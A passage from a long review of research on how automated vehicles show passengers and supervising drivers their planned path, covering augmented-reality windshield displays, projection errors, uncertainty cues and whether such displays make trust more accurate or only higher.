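| Target speed | "0 km/h" or "30 km/h" | Whether the car will slow down | Direction |
| Words | "Waiting for oncoming car" | The reason for the manoeuvre | Reading time, and a passenger must know the language |

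Müller and colleagues designed several of these elements for augmented reality. They drew the path as white chevrons on the road because a viewer can tell the direction from a single chevron without seeing the whole path. They considered showing acceleration too but left it out to avoid overloading passengers. A yellow bar marked where the car would stop, and an arrow floated above the bar to make it visible from further away. When the car planned to merge between two vehicles, a green bar filled the gap between them. The path alone would not show which vehicles the car would go between.

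The same graphic can also mean different things. An arrow from a navigation system means the driver should turn, but an identical arrow in an automated car can mean that the car will turn by itself. Müller and colleagues call the first arrow "instructive" and the second "declarative". This is one of four distinctions in their taxonomy, AR4CAD. The others are whether a graphic concerns the car's actions, other road users or a fixed location; whether it highlights a visible object or depicts something that isn't there; and how closely its position matches the outside world.

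When 65 visualisations from earlier research were classified with the taxonomy, 91% were instructive. Most existing designs therefore come from manual driving, where graphics guide the person steering. A supervising driver used to such graphics might mistake the car's plan for a request to take the wheel.

### Should the path match the road or the feel of the ride?

A display of a coming bend could show how sharply the road curves or how much sideways acceleration people in the car will feel. The acceleration depends on the car's speed as well as the sharpness of the bend. In *HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*, Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues compared these approaches in two studies on German roads. They wanted a display that would let a supervising driver compare the bend the car had detected with the real one.

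In each study, 24 drivers sat in the left front seat of a right-hand-drive Opel and imagined they were supervising it. A hat with a side flap hid the actual driver. In the first study, which had no display, participants rated the sharpness of 29 bends, and their ratings rose with sideways acceleration (a correlation of 0.81). This seemed to favour showing acceleration, but each bend had a fixed speed, and tighter bends also tended to produce more sideways acceleration.

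The second study separated curve radius from acceleration by taking people round the same 15 bends at two speeds. Participants first used a slider to choose the picture that matched the road ahead, from a straight road to a tight curve. They chose similar pictures at both speeds. They then rode with two automatic displays, one based on radius and the other on expected acceleration. Most preferred the radius display. Participants rated it as more useful (p = 0.022), but the difference in satisfaction was not significant.

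This preference may be partly due to how much the pictures changed. On a motorway bend with a radius of 776 metres, the radius display reached picture 9 out of 13. The acceleration display reached only picture 4 at 130 km/h and picture 2 at 90 km/h, so it may have seemed to barely respond to the bend. Rittger and colleagues accept that a different conversion from acceleration to pictures might have worked better.

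The studies still give a fair reason to make a drawn path follow the shape of the road and to convey speed or braking separately. They offer little evidence about trust because the researchers did not measure it. The display also never showed a wrong bend, which is when a supervising driver would need it most.

### Combining pictures and words

In *What's the Robo-Driver up to?*, Fröhlich, Schatz and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which visitors to a research exhibition sat in a parked automated bus and watched films of it braking and turning. An extra display explained the bus's behaviour with text, icons or augmented reality (graphics laid over a video of the road). Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that none of the three should be used alone, because their strengths complement each other. They also found that showing the bus had recognised a hazard may matter more than showing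 which way it would turn.

Two documents from the German Aerospace Center support similar conclusions. *Towards User Transparency of a Vehicle's Driving Behavior* (2025) describes a comparison of text, abstract graphics and both together. It focuses on minimal risk manoeuvres, in which a vehicle that can't safely continue brings itself to a stop. Brandt and Brandenburg, in *How Automated Driving Systems can show their behavior*, report that their displays improved understanding, predictability and trust compared with a baseline, and that a combined design scored highest. The extra information did not make the experience worse.

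A combined design contains more information as well as more formats, so its higher score may not be due to the mix of formats. But the formats do serve different purposes at the van, where the path shows whether the car will wait and a few words can explain that it is waiting for the oncoming car.

### Where to put the display

The instrument cluster is directly in front of the driver and already shows speed, so a driver supervising the automation knows where to look. But the driver has to look down, and other passengers may not see the cluster at all. Everyone in the front row can see a centre screen, and it has room for a map of the surroundings, but the driver has to look away from the road for longer. A headrest screen is useful only to passengers in the back, who can't take over driving.

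Riders in a shared vehicle may face different directions. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 56 first-time riders of an automated bus in Vienna, after a ten-minute ride, where information screens should go. Forty-five per cent wanted a screen in their line of sight and 45% wanted more than one screen. The seats faced both directions, so a single screen would have been behind some riders. Twenty-eight per cent suggested placing screens high up to keep the view outside clear, and 7% mentioned their phones.

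A head-up display shows the planned manoeuvre close to the view of the road, which lets a supervising driver compare it with the traffic without looking far away. Detjen, Salini and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transparent Behavior of Automated Vehicles*, designed and evaluated head-up display concepts that communicate the car's intended motion to make the car more predictable.

An ordinary head-up display uses graphics that stay in one place on the display, which Riegler, Riener and Holzmann (2021) call "screen-fixed" in *Augmented Reality for Future Mobility*. If it shows an arrow to the left, the driver still has to work out which gap or side street the arrow refers to. An augmented-reality windshield can use "world-fixed" graphics, which appear attached to the road or to another vehicle. The driver doesn't have to match these graphics to the scene, but they cover part of it.

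People seem to mind this loss of view. Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018), in *Catch My Drift*, surveyed 51 people before designing a windshield display. Most said more information would make them feel safer, but they were not willing to give up a clear view for it. The researchers therefore kept most fixed panels away from the centre and showed many of them only when relevant.

Research on world-fixed graphics is also ahead of the hardware. Seventy-eight per cent of the visualisations that Müller and colleagues classified matched the position and orientation of things in the real world. Yet in 2022 they wrote that existing head-up displays could place an image about ten metres away but could not vary the depth continuously. A path that runs from the bonnet into the distance has to be drawn at continuously varying depths.

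### How a planned path becomes a line on the windshield

Drawing a world-fixed path means finding the spot on the display that lines up with each point on the road, as seen from the driver's eyes. The software does this in several steps:

1. It takes the positions in the planned trajectory, which are usually measured from a fixed point on a map.
2. It converts each position into vehicle coordinates by subtracting the car's current position and allowing for the direction it is facing. A point might now be 42 metres ahead and one metre to the left.
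3. It subtracts the position of the driver's eyes, which gives each point's distance ahead of the eyes, its distance to the side and its depth below them.
4. It finds where a straight line from the eyes to the road point crosses the display's virtual image, which seems to float in front of the car.
5. It turns that position into pixels and corrects for the distortion caused by the curved glass.

The fourth step needs only similar triangles. Suppose a road point is *d* metres ahead of the eyes, *s* metres to one side and *h* metres below them, and the virtual image is *D* metres away. The software must draw the point *D* × *s* / *d* metres to that side and *D* × *h* / *d* metres below eye level. Dividing by *d* makes distant objects look small and close to the horizon.

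At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres each second, so a three-second plan covers about 42 metres. The table assumes a flat road, a constant speed and eyes 1.2 metres above the ground. The tangent of the angle below the horizon is 1.2 divided by the distance in metres.

| Time ahead | Distance ahead | Angle below the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 10 m | 6.8° |
| 1 s | 14 m | 4.9° |
| 2 s | 28 m | 2.5° |
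| 3 s | 42 m | 1.6° |

The end of the planned path gives the most warning but is the hardest to see. The last second of the plan takes up less than one degree of the visual field, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, and the second before that takes up about two and a half degrees.

### What delay and movement do to the line

If calculating and drawing the image takes a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time. A stopping line would then appear 1.4 metres too far ahead, though the error shrinks as the car slows. Software can reduce this error by estimating where the car will be when the image appears.

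When the car rotates, a delay causes larger errors at the far end of the displayed path. In a bend that turns the car by ten degrees per second, a 0.1-second delay puts the line one degree off. The error is 17 centimetres at ten metres but about 70 centimetres at 42 metres, enough to make the path look as if it will clip a parked car.

Braking tips the nose of the car down, and the display tips with it. If the software doesn't correct for one degree of tilt, a mark meant to appear 42 metres ahead appears only 26 metres ahead. A bump or a change in the slope of the road can cause a similar error. A stopping line is therefore hardest to place during sharp braking, when people are most likely to want it.

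Head movement adds an error that depends on how far away the virtual image is. If the driver leans five centimetres to the right and the software doesn't correct for it, the far end of a 42-metre path appears to shift left across the road. The shift is about one metre with an image two metres away, the distance Lindemann and colleagues assumed, and only about 16 centimetres with an image ten metres away. It equals the sideways head movement multiplied by (*d* / *D* − 1), where *d* is the distance to the point on the road and *D* is the distance to the virtual image.

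A camera that tracks the eyes can correct this, but it adds a delay. Riegler and colleagues note that a lag between head movement and the image can cause motion sickness. Augmented-reality glasses are especially sensitive to this lag because the display moves with the head, unlike a windshield. If someone turns their head at 60 degrees per second and the image lags by a fiftieth of a second, the far end of the path is almost a metre out of place.

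An inaccurately drawn path could reduce trust even when the planner is working perfectly, because the passenger can't tell a drawing error from a driving error. A small picture of the road on an ordinary screen takes more effort to interpret, but it avoids this problem because the path can't appear to lead into the kerb when the viewer leans over.

### How far ahead to look

A ten-metre line, like the one Li and colleagues used in their 2025 simulator study, covers two seconds of travel at 18 km/h, 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h and less than 0.3 seconds at 130 km/h. A driver at motorway speed would hardly have time to notice that the line had bent before the car followed it. A line that covers a fixed time, and so gets longer as speed increases, makes more sense.

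A longer line gives more warning, but it covers more of the road and is more likely to be wrong because it relies on rougher forecasts of what other road users will do. When the car revises its plan, the far end of the line moves most. Colour and fading can show that the far end is uncertain. Without these cues, a passenger may see only a line that keeps changing.

A map-like view from above avoids the compression because, at a steady speed, each second of the plan takes up the same length on the screen. The third second is as easy to see as the first. A centre or headrest screen is therefore better for longer plans, although a windshield is better for showing exactly where the car will go next.

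Designers can also announce the manoeuvre before showing the path. The message "Giving way at the junction" can remain true for ten seconds while the planner adjusts the exact stopping point many times. Lindemann and colleagues designed a windshield display with a panel that showed whether the car planned to yield or drive on as it approached a junction. Another panel counted down to the next traffic light change. A stopping bar appeared on the road only when the car had to brake hard.

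### Light, sound, vibration and the car's own motion

Every method described so far works only if someone looks at it, and the busy passengers whom Rottmann and colleagues studied on a German test track rarely did. Such passengers may notice only a signal that requires no reading.

A strip of lights can show an intended manoeuvre at the edge of a passenger's vision. It can show that the car is about to brake or move left, but not how far left. The designer also has to invent a code for the lights, and people have to learn it, for example whether a light on the left means a hazard or a turn in that direction.

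Passengers can notice a sound while reading, and a spoken message can include both the manoeuvre and the reason for it. But sound also reaches everyone else in the vehicle, including people who are asleep. A vibrating seat is more private and can indicate left or right, though it unsettled some passengers in the 2021 shuttle experiment. In shared control, the vehicle can give the cue through the steering wheel.

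Lindemann and colleagues left sound and vibration largely out of their design because these convey less complex information in a short time. They suggest using these cues to alert people that an explanation has appeared on the windshield, or to guide their eyes to the right part of it. This combination is sensible for a supervising driver, though they did not test it.

The car can also signal a manoeuvre through its motion. It can slow down slightly before it has to, or drift towards one side of the lane before changing lanes. Researchers have also explored small, deliberate rolling movements of the car body as a signal to the driver. These cues are hard to overlook and need no screen. However, they convey very little detail, and the extra movement could bother passengers who already feel sick.

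### Comparing complete displays

Comparing a display with no display rarely shows which design is best. In the 2021 emergency-braking study by Colley and colleagues, every display did better than no display, but the displays hardly differed in trust. Müller and colleagues cite this pattern as a reason for starting with a full display in their simulator study and removing elements from it.

The 18 participants were employees and interns at Bosch, and 17 of them gave usable results. Wearing augmented-reality glasses in a mock-up of a car, they watched two films of under 30 seconds each. In one, the car turned right into an empty street, and in the other, it merged into a gap between two vehicles. Everyone saw each film with the full display and with one group of elements missing: the car's actions (path, speed and, when merging, the chosen gap), the markers on other vehicles, or the signs that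 roadside sensors were covering the area.

In the film of the car merging, trust averaged 3.84 out of 5 with the full display. It fell below 3 when the researchers removed either the car's actions or the markers on other vehicles from the display. In the film of the turn into an empty street, only removing the markers lowered trust significantly, from 3.59 to 2.82. In both films, people found the car harder to understand when the display didn't show its actions.

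Showing the car's intentions therefore seems to have mattered more for trust when the car had to negotiate with traffic, although a study of 17 people can't establish this difference firmly. Participants had also just heard an explanation of every element, so they were likely to notice when one was missing. The path disappeared along with the speed and the gap, so its separate effect on trust is unknown.

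Lindemann and colleagues tested a fuller design with 32 people in a three-dimensional simulator. Each person took four three-minute drives through a city, in clear weather and in fog, with and without the explanatory windshield. Besides the panels and the stopping bar, the windshield outlined hazards and used red arrows to show where cross traffic was coming from. At set moments the simulation stopped, the screens went black, and participants answered questions about their surroundings, why the car had acted as it did and what it would do next.

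| Measure | Clear, without | Clear, with | Fog, without | Fog, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the awareness questions | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 5.53 | 4.12 | 5.38 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.22 | 4.59 | 3.19 |

People in fog with the display scored higher than people in clear weather without it. These gains are large, and the awareness test makes them more convincing than ratings alone would. But the display showed the answers to some of the questions, such as which directions other cars were coming from. The gains also can't be attributed to showing a planned path because the display never drew a continuous one, even though more than two thirds of those surveyed had wanted to see the car's imminent trajectory.

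The simulator also avoided the design's hardest technical problem, because the road graphics appeared at the true depth of the objects they marked, rather than on an image two metres away, and the system tracked each participant's head. On a real windshield, delay, tilt and head movement would all cause errors in the same stopping bar. Even in the simulator's favourable conditions, 22% of participants felt the graphics blocked their view to some extent.

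### Letting ratings choose the settings

Designers can't test every combination of these choices. In OptiCarVis, a method from Ulm University, a computer uses each person's ratings to search for a good combination of 16 windshield display settings. Seven settings switch an item on or off, such as the car's own path, the predicted paths of others or cars hidden behind buildings. These seven alone allow 128 combinations. The other nine control size or opacity.

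The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which is designed for cases where each test is slow and the results are noisy. In the version that starts from scratch, a person takes a 33-second simulated ride with a randomly chosen design and rates it for trust, predictability, safety, mental effort, usefulness and looks. After five rides, the software builds a statistical model that predicts how the person would rate designs they haven't seen and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks a design that looks promising or whose ratings would improve the model a lot, collects new ratings and updates the model. It does this ten times.

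The goals can conflict because an extra item may make the car easier to predict but more tiring to follow. The software therefore looks for designs that can't be improved on one rating without getting worse on another. Other versions begin with a design from experts or the user instead of the five random rides.

Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) report in *OptiCarVis* that the method improved trust, acceptance, perceived safety and predictability without increasing mental effort. Their analysis included comparisons with no display. The three-day follow-up by Colley and colleagues offers less support for an immediate advantage, because all six groups, including the one with no display, gave similar ratings on the first day. Across all three days, they compared the designs with each other but not directly with no display.

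Over the three days, people whose design came from an optimiser that started from scratch reported higher trust than people with the expert design (p = 0.006). They also found the car more predictable (p = 0.033) and felt safer (p = 0.035). Searches that began with an expert's or a user's design showed no reliable advantage over the designs made by experts or users. Starting from the expert design did save time, since that search achieved about 95% of its first-day improvement within roughly seven rides.

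Practice could explain part of the optimiser's lead. People who started from scratch took 15 short rides before judging their final design, while those with the expert design took none. The Guangzhou taxi study suggested that the experience of riding can itself raise trust. But people whose search began with an existing design took 10 short rides and did not show the same advantage. With only about 12 people per group, it is hard to tell whether practice, the design or chance made the difference.

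The expert design may also have been easy to beat, because it averaged eight experts' settings and an average can be a compromise that none of them would have chosen. If half the experts wanted a bold path and the other half a faint one, the result would be a medium path that neither half wanted.

Final designs still varied considerably between people, which Colley and colleagues interpret as reflecting real personal preferences. But fifteen noisy ratings of a display with 16 settings could produce some of that variation on their own. Users in the 2025 study wanted to change the design themselves even when they were satisfied with the result, so a settings menu would be useful alongside the optimiser.

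The choice of goal matters more than the search method. The optimiser searches for designs that get higher trust ratings, and those ratings don't measure how well the car drives. If the car often misjudged gaps, the optimiser would still search for the display that made passengers trust the car most.

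## Does the display make trust accurate, or only higher?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used a single car that drove well. In most of them, a display would have looked successful even if it raised trust equally in good and bad cars, without helping passengers tell which car to worry about. There is fair evidence that people can recognise a dangerous plan drawn on a photograph. The evidence that showing the plan during a drive makes trust more accurate is much weaker, because researchers have rarely compared good and bad automation with and without the display.

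### A test for calibration

Suppose two automated cars look identical, but one handles 98 of every 100 difficult junctions and the other only 70. Passengers rate their trust in each car from 1 to 7, first without a display and then with each of two displays. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Trust in the reliable car | Trust in the unreliable car | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
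| No display | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| Reassuring display | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 0.5 |
| Revealing display | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The reassuring display raises trust by one point in both cars, so passengers are no better at telling the reliable car from the unreliable one. The added trust is welcome in the reliable car but dangerous in the other. The revealing display raises trust by one point in the reliable car and lowers it by 1.5 points in the unreliable one. Researchers who tested only the reliable car would find the two displays equally good. If they averaged over both cars, they would prefer the reassuring display and conclude that the revealing one slightly lowers trust.

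What matters for calibration is how much a display widens the gap between the two cars:

(good car − bad car, with the display) − (good car − bad car, without it)

This difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the reassuring display and 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the revealing display. To calculate it, researchers need at least two levels of reliability, either from two systems or from one system in some situations it handles well and others it handles badly.

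A wide gap in trust between the two cars doesn't show that trust is accurate, because people could still trust both too much. Excessive trust is harder to check, since nobody knows what rating out of 7 a car deserves if it copes with 70 junctions in 100. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers usually judge calibration instead of measuring it. For example, they can call trust poorly calibrated when someone distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law. Behaviour provides a firmer check, because researchers can record whether people step in when the car is about to fail and leave it alone when it isn't.

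Most studies of displays don't allow either check. As *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out, much research still relies on a single overall rating of trust. Colley and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that a real evaluation of calibration would have to define the automation's capability and compare different levels of it. The increase in trust they found from showing the planned path could therefore have made trust either more or less accurate.

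### A wrong path can reveal a failure

A level 3 car can't ask the driver to take over because of a problem it hasn't noticed. Researchers call this a silent failure.

Suppose the car is about to pass the parked van and its sensors miss the oncoming car. The planner receives a list of objects that omits the oncoming car, treats the other lane as clear and plans to pull out. The software detects no fault, so no alarm sounds. But the displayed path now curves into the other lane, and a driver who can see both the path and the oncoming car can spot the conflict before the car starts to turn.

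This works because human eyes and automated sensors often fail in different circumstances. It wouldn't help if thick fog hid the oncoming car from both. It also requires the display to show the plan the car is actually following.

An online photo experiment from 2023 tested whether people can use a path in this way. Its 394 participants, all licensed drivers living in Australia, looked at photographs of traffic with a "shared intended pathway" drawn on the road, as a head-up display might show it. The path was green if the car would accelerate, yellow if it would cruise and red if it would brake. Each scene had a safe version, in which the path showed a suitable manoeuvre, and an unsafe version, in which it showed a dangerous one. Some photos also had blue boxes around the road users and signs that the car had recognised.

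Participants were right 87% of the time when asked whether a human needed to intervene. Their trust averaged 5.46 out of 7 when the planned path was safe and 2.24 when it was unsafe. This difference is the clearest evidence that a displayed path can make people trust a car in one situation and distrust it in another.

The 87% may be slightly too high. The researchers report 3,151 answers, almost exactly eight per person, although each person saw only six photos. Participants also had to answer two practice questions correctly before they could continue. If the total includes those answers, accuracy on the six real photos was about 83%.

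The boxes had no significant effect on accuracy, speed or trust. Average trust was 3.87 with them and 3.84 without. But the boxes were the same in the safe and unsafe versions of a scene, so they gave no clue to the right answer, and the result doesn't show that boxes are useless. A fairer test would leave out the box around a pedestrian the car had failed to detect.

### What the photographs leave out

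The experiment shows that people can read a path, but every photo included one, so it can't show whether they would catch more failures with a path than without. Without the path, the safe and unsafe versions of a scene would have looked identical, and participants could only have guessed. But drivers in a moving car have other clues, such as whether it is slowing down for a pedestrian.

The instructions also told participants to answer "yes" if the path showed an unsafe manoeuvre, and gave an example of each kind. One of the three trust statements was "I trust the vehicle to avoid an unsafe manoeuvre ahead". Someone who has just seen a path leading to a crash will almost automatically disagree with this, so part of the 3.2-point gap only shows that people understood the picture.

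A bigger problem is that drivers may not have enough time to react. When the path was unsafe, participants took an average of 4.8 seconds to answer, including the time to move the cursor and click. At 50 km/h, a three-second plan covers 42 metres. Hard braking takes up about 14 of them, which leaves 28 metres, or two seconds, for the driver to notice the problem and react. A driver already watching the road should be faster than someone looking at a new photo, but a driver looking up from a phone may not be.

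People responded to unsafe photos about 1.2 seconds faster than to safe ones, but made more mistakes on the unsafe ones. The researchers suggest that the imminent crash made people rush. On the road, these mistakes would be the more dangerous kind, because the driver would leave a failing car in control.

Real failures are also much rarer than those in the experiment. If, for example, one manoeuvre in 1,000 were unsafe and a driver judged 87% of both safe and unsafe manoeuvres correctly, the driver would intervene needlessly about 150 times for every failure caught. Most people would soon become more reluctant to intervene and so miss more of the real failures. Drivers also become less attentive over time. When Greenlee and colleagues had 22 people watch for dangerously stopped cars during simulated automated driving, the detection rate fell by more than 30% over 40 minutes.

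### Should trust survive a malfunction?

A displayed path can reveal a failure before it happens, and information about the system may also affect trust after a failure. In *The More You Know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019) measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in two simulator experiments. In the first, the system handed control back to every participant, and some also experienced a malfunction. Trust fell after these events and recovered as the drive continued without errors. In the second, the participants who received more information about the system before the drive did not lose trust after a malfunction.

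Trust stayed the same after the car did something wrong. Whether that trust was accurate depends on what people had expected. Someone who already knows that a car struggles with faded lane markings learns little when it does so, and has no reason to change their mind. Someone who expected a perfect car and still doesn't react to a malfunction trusts it too much. Participants also got their information before the drive, so the result is weak evidence about how a path that changes during the drive affects trust.

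Colley and colleagues attributed the lower ratings in their 2022 experiment to earlier overtrust. They may be right, but the experiment used only one car and did not measure how much trust that car deserved. Without such a measure, researchers can interpret any result as better calibration, whether trust rises, falls or stays the same.

Omeiza and colleagues came closer to a real test because they varied how many of the car's perception errors passengers heard about. In one ride, the spoken explanations were vague and called every pedestrian a "road user". In two others, the explanations were detailed and exposed few errors in one ride and many in the other. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

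| Explanations | Explanations with an obvious error | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Feeling of wanting to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers evidently noticed the difference between the two detailed rides. They felt significantly less safe when half the explanations were wrong (p = 0.017), and 25 of the 39 called those explanations implausible, compared with three when only one explanation was wrong. Six passengers expressed distrust after the ride with many errors, and none did after the ride with one error.

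It is debatable whether this loss of confidence was accurate. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides, so its driving gave passengers no reason to feel less safe. But a car that mistakes pedestrians for cyclists will predict their movements badly, and one that detects a green light as switched off may eventually do something dangerous. A passenger who became wary after a dozen such mistakes was probably being sensible.

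The experiment lacked an important comparison between rides with few errors and rides with many when both had vague explanations. Passengers could hardly have told those rides apart, because the researchers wrote the vague explanations to hide mistakes. So detailed explanations probably help people judge how well a car perceives its surroundings. However, Omeiza and colleagues used their questionnaire to measure safety and anxiety, not trust, and none of the explanations showed the planned path.

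The results on wanting to take over are harder to interpret. Passengers wanted to take over significantly more on the ride with many errors than on the vague one (p = 0.017), but not significantly more than on the ride with one error (p = 0.61). Omeiza and colleagues conclude that revealing errors doesn't necessarily make passengers want control. With 39 people, the second comparison is weak evidence for this, and more participants mentioned taking over after the ride with many errors (seven) than after the ride with one (two).

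### Showing how sure the car is

Software can also estimate how likely its plans and forecasts are to be wrong. Displaying this uncertainty could calibrate trust directly, by letting people relax when it is low and watch the road when it is high, but only if it rises when the software is more likely to be wrong. It may not rise in a silent failure, because the software can't estimate uncertainty about an oncoming vehicle it hasn't detected. A displayed path can still reveal such a failure, so uncertainty information can supplement the path but not replace it.

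The first experiment in the 2023 paper by Colley and colleagues compared ways of drawing uncertainty. Each of 280 people watched one two-minute film of a simulated drive through a busy city. The film for the baseline group had no lines. In the other twelve films, lines marked the car's own path and those of other vehicles, in every combination of three features:

- The shape was a single line, a double line marking the vehicle's edges, or a cone that allowed for possible deviations.
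- The shape was either white or coloured, from blue near the vehicle (certain) to red at the far end (uncertain).
- The shape was either solid throughout or faded towards the far end.

None of the twelve designs differed significantly from the baseline on trust, perceived safety or mental effort. Fading made the system harder to understand (p = 0.006), except when the shape was a coloured double line. On a separate situation awareness questionnaire, people reported better understanding with the single line than with the double line. Colley and colleagues write in their abstract that colour conveyed uncertainty best, but also report that no design was clearly best. They chose the coloured line for their second experiment partly because earlier researchers had used colour and a line.

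Finding no effect on trust isn't very informative because, with about 22 people in each group, comparing one design with the baseline would reliably detect only a difference of at least almost 0.9 standard deviations. That is about three times the gain from showing the path in the second experiment.

The display also contained no real information about the car's reliability. The simulated car followed a known route and predicted everything perfectly, yet the far end of its lines still turned red or faded, and the length of that section depended only on speed. A viewer could learn that distant forecasts are less certain, but not that the car's predictions were unreliable at a particular junction. If the red lines had lowered trust in this car, they would have made trust less accurate, because its predictions were always right.

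The second experiment used a real prediction system, and one participant said the colours made them doubt whether the car could handle the driving. Colley and colleagues argue that such nervousness can be desirable, depending on what the person believed beforehand. This is reasonable, but people may misread the display. A red tip three seconds ahead can be normal, and a passenger who takes it as a warning will worry on every ride.

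### Which signals of uncertainty people understand

Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, asked people to sort visual signals from low to high uncertainty. They ordered changes in hue and several kinds of animation consistently and liked these signals. This suggests that a driver could understand a change in colour without much training, although a sorting task doesn't show whether the driver would notice it on the road.

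Kunze also tested uncertainty displays in a driving simulator. A symbol with human characteristics in the instrument cluster improved trust calibration and situation awareness, but drivers found it tiring to keep glancing at it. A later design let them notice changes without looking directly at the display, which reduced the effort of monitoring and kept the benefits for trust and driving. Adding separate information about individual driving functions could increase workload.

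The results of two 2013 experiments seem to conflict on trust. Beller and colleagues displayed a symbol with human characteristics when the automation reached its limits. Drivers who saw it trusted the system more, were more aware of the situation and had more time left before a collision when they took over. Helldin and colleagues showed the car's certainty as a row of bars. Drivers who saw the bars also took over faster, but trusted the automation less than drivers who didn't.

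So drivers responded better with either display, even though the symbol raised reported trust and the bars lowered it. A symbol that appears only at the car's limits may reassure drivers the rest of the time, while permanent bars may keep reminding them that the car can fail. Jansen and colleagues suggest that bars lower trust because they don't show what the car is unsure about.

The lower trust in Helldin and colleagues' experiment may well have been an improvement. A driver who fully trusts a car on a snowy road where it can barely detect the lane markings should trust it less once a display shows high uncertainty. The driver then puts the phone away and is ready when the car loses the lane. Drivers who saw the bars also spent longer on other activities, which suggests that they learned when they could look away and didn't simply reject the automation.

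However, lower trust isn't always more accurate. If the same display made drivers equally suspicious on a clear, dry motorway, they might switch off a system that drives well there. Jansen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which bars and percentages lowered trust and made people take longer to interact with the system. Whether that lower trust was well calibrated also depends on how reliable the system was.

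### Does trust become more accurate over several days?

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch six films of city driving over three days, one each morning and evening. Software coloured the pedestrians, vehicles and signs it detected and put icons above pedestrians to show whether it predicted they would cross. The display showed the software's real mistakes directly instead of adding a measure of confidence.

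Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety also rose, from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the visualisations made expectations match what such cars can do.

The results don't show whether the display made trust accurate or only higher. Trust rose over the three days while the software stayed the same, so people must have trusted it too little at the start, too much at the end, or both. Nobody watched the films without the display, so the rise may simply reflect familiarity, as in the Guangzhou taxis. The car never had an accident because a person was driving it, but participants may have given the software credit for that.

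Ten of the 25 people who commented described the detection or prediction as unreliable. The software marked a statue as a person, missed people at a bus stop and kept changing its prediction of whether pedestrians would cross. One participant complained that it mistook many lights for signs at night. Yet participants rated the car's ability to detect vehicles slightly higher in the evening than in the morning, at 5.84 out of 7 compared with 5.68. The evening film always came second, so growing familiarity could explain the increase, but the average ratings show no drop in trust when the display was worse.

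Participants could see what the car had detected but not its planned path, and some asked for the path or for signals before the car turned or braked. Because participants never saw the path, the study can't show whether people would calibrate their trust better over time if they could compare the car's plan with what it did next.

### Knowing the limits without driving better

Even people who understand a system's limits may not respond well when it reaches them. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023), 40 drivers used a simulated level 2 car in three weekly sessions. The car sometimes stopped steering in sharp bends, in fog or on roads without clear markings. Half the drivers had a basic display. The rest also saw a cloud that turned yellow and then red as the car neared a limit, with a message about the cause, and they received sounds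 and vibrations when the automation stopped.

The extra warnings improved drivers' knowledge of the automation but didn't reliably improve their driving. In fog, drivers with the warnings stayed closer to the centre of the lane after the automation stopped steering, deviating by about 0.3 metres on average, compared with 0.43 metres for drivers without them. Driving didn't differ significantly between the displays in bends, on roads with erased markings or in traffic jams. The advantage in fog appeared in the first session, so it can't be a result of weeks of learning.

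Monsaingeon and colleagues wanted the warnings to produce appropriate trust, but they hypothesized that the warnings would increase trust. Each drive included 16 events that the automation could handle and four that it couldn't, so the design was well suited to testing calibration. But the researchers asked about trust only once, after the drive, so they couldn't check whether it was high during the 16 events and low during the other four.

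### What people report and what they do

*How Can I Trust You?* (2025) followed trust more closely. Forty drivers used level 3 automation on a simulated motorway and could watch YouTube on a tablet. On the low-risk drive, it was sunny and the car drove reliably. On the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly, and participants believed that half their pay depended on their driving performance.

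| Measure | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

When people here said they trusted the car less, they also relied on it less, taking over more often and watching the road more. They did this without seeing the car's planned path, by responding to the weather and to what the car did. People already notice risk fairly well on their own, so a display has to help them notice it better or earlier.

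On a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Reported trust fell by about a third, whether the failures came early or late in the drive. Among drivers who experienced them early, trust then recovered fully over several ratings. Drivers also watched the road more after the failures and then relaxed again, but they did not take measurably longer to relax than to react. A driver might therefore go back to watching videos while still reporting less trust than before.

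The full recovery in trust doesn't seem well calibrated, even though the car was working properly again. The car had just left its lane without warning, and participants had only about ten smooth minutes as evidence that it wouldn't do so again. A cautious driver would have ended the trip trusting it somewhat less than at the start.

In other experiments, behaviour changes while reported trust does not. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* compared assistants that gave accurate information 67% or 100% of the time. Reported trust did not change significantly, but when drivers had to ask for information, they followed fewer takeover requests from the inaccurate assistant than from the accurate one. Researchers using only a questionnaire might have concluded that drivers didn't care about the assistant's mistakes.

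This difference disappeared when the assistant explained, without being asked, what was happening and why. Drivers then followed the inaccurate assistant's requests about as often as the accurate one's. That was the right response if the requests were justified and only the explanations were wrong, because ignoring a justified takeover request may lead to a crash. But if the requests were also unreliable, the fuller explanations had made drivers worse at telling a good assistant from a bad one.

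## How does seeing the plan affect acceptance of shared control?

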